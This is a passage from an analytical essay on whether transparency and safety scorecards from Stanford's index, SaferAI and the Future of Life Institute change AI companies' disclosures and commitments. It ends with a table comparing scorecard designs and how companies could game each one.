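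Other companies became less open. Meta's score fell from 60 points to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. According to the index's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports, down from 74% in 2024. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. If Meta and OpenAI valued high grades, they did little to keep them.

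The drop in the average from 58 to 41 exaggerates the retreat because the companies and the indicators both changed. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell only from about 55 to about 49, and two of them, IBM and Writer, improved a lot. But some of the retreat is real. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

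Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the table. This fits the idea that a grade can embarrass a company into doing the minimum, but these companies also face similar lawsuits and competitors, which could explain their similar scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* emphasises how much individual companies choose to prioritise transparency, and gives less weight to industry-wide incentives.

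For the safety scorecards, the record consists mostly of a few public replies and some changes in rank:

- SaferAI gave Google DeepMind twice Meta's score in October 2024, but by July 2025 Meta was ahead. Semafor quotes DeepMind's commitment to developing AI safely and reports its objection that SaferAI had not taken all its safety efforts into account. DeepMind disputed what the grade covered and did not announce any change in response.
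- Five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition of its index, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Taking part in a survey is a response to the scorecard, but it does not make a model any safer.
- Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index and that xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But repeated grading did not stop the four leading companies from weakening or dropping their commitments to pause.

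Meta's case shows how hard it is to tell what caused an improvement. Meta had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by early 2025, which fell between SaferAI's two sets of ratings. It published a new framework in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect in California. Meta may have wanted better grades, but it would have had reasons to publish both documents even without a scorecard.

The same problem affects the transparency index. Bommasani and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to explain why companies change their behaviour, since companies rarely give their reasons and several pressures act at once. Customers may push for openness, while copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data and competition discourages them from describing their computing power. Mistral's commercial decision to switch from a model anyone could download to one it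 kept private probably lowered its score.

A comparison with companies that nobody had graded would help, and Bommasani and colleagues describe one from another part of AI. In 2017, researchers tested three commercial face recognition systems and found that they worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, the gaps in those systems had shrunk considerably, while two systems that the researchers had not tested before had gaps as large as the first three had in 2017. This is better evidence that testing changed behaviour, although the researchers did not choose the companies at random and the untested ones may have differed in other ways.

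The graders of AI companies could run a similar comparison by grading a random half of the smaller developers a year before the others. With perhaps a dozen companies in each half, they would detect only a large effect. They would have to measure the companies' conduct as well as the text of their commitments, or they could mistake an improvement in the writing for an increase in protection.

### The designs compared

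The table assumes that developers care at least somewhat about their grades. The row for text alone describes scorecards like SaferAI's, which the other designs try to improve on.

| Design | What the grader needs to know | What it rewards | How a developer can game it | Reader it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | The wording of each commitment | Strict or detailed promises, whether or not the developer can keep them | Promise what nobody will test | A regulator or lawyer checking what a company has put in writing |
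| Plain product, pS | S and p for each commitment | Moderate promises that the developer will probably keep | Promise only what it already does; neglect the fallback | A reader who wants a rough ranking and has no information on fallbacks |
| Full formula, pS + (1 − p)F | S, p and F for each commitment | Promises that raise expected protection, and good ordinary safeguards | Build a record on easy promises to raise the grader's estimate of p | A government or insurer planning for how much protection to expect |
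| Two separate scores | S and p, with a range for each | Improvement on either score without a loss on the other | Advertise the better score | A researcher or journalist who wants to check the grader's judgement |
| Revision penalty | Every old version, the reasons for changes and how close the trigger was | Keeping promises in force, or explaining their withdrawal | Write vaguely from the start; break a promise without changing the text | Someone following one company over time, such as an investor or employee |
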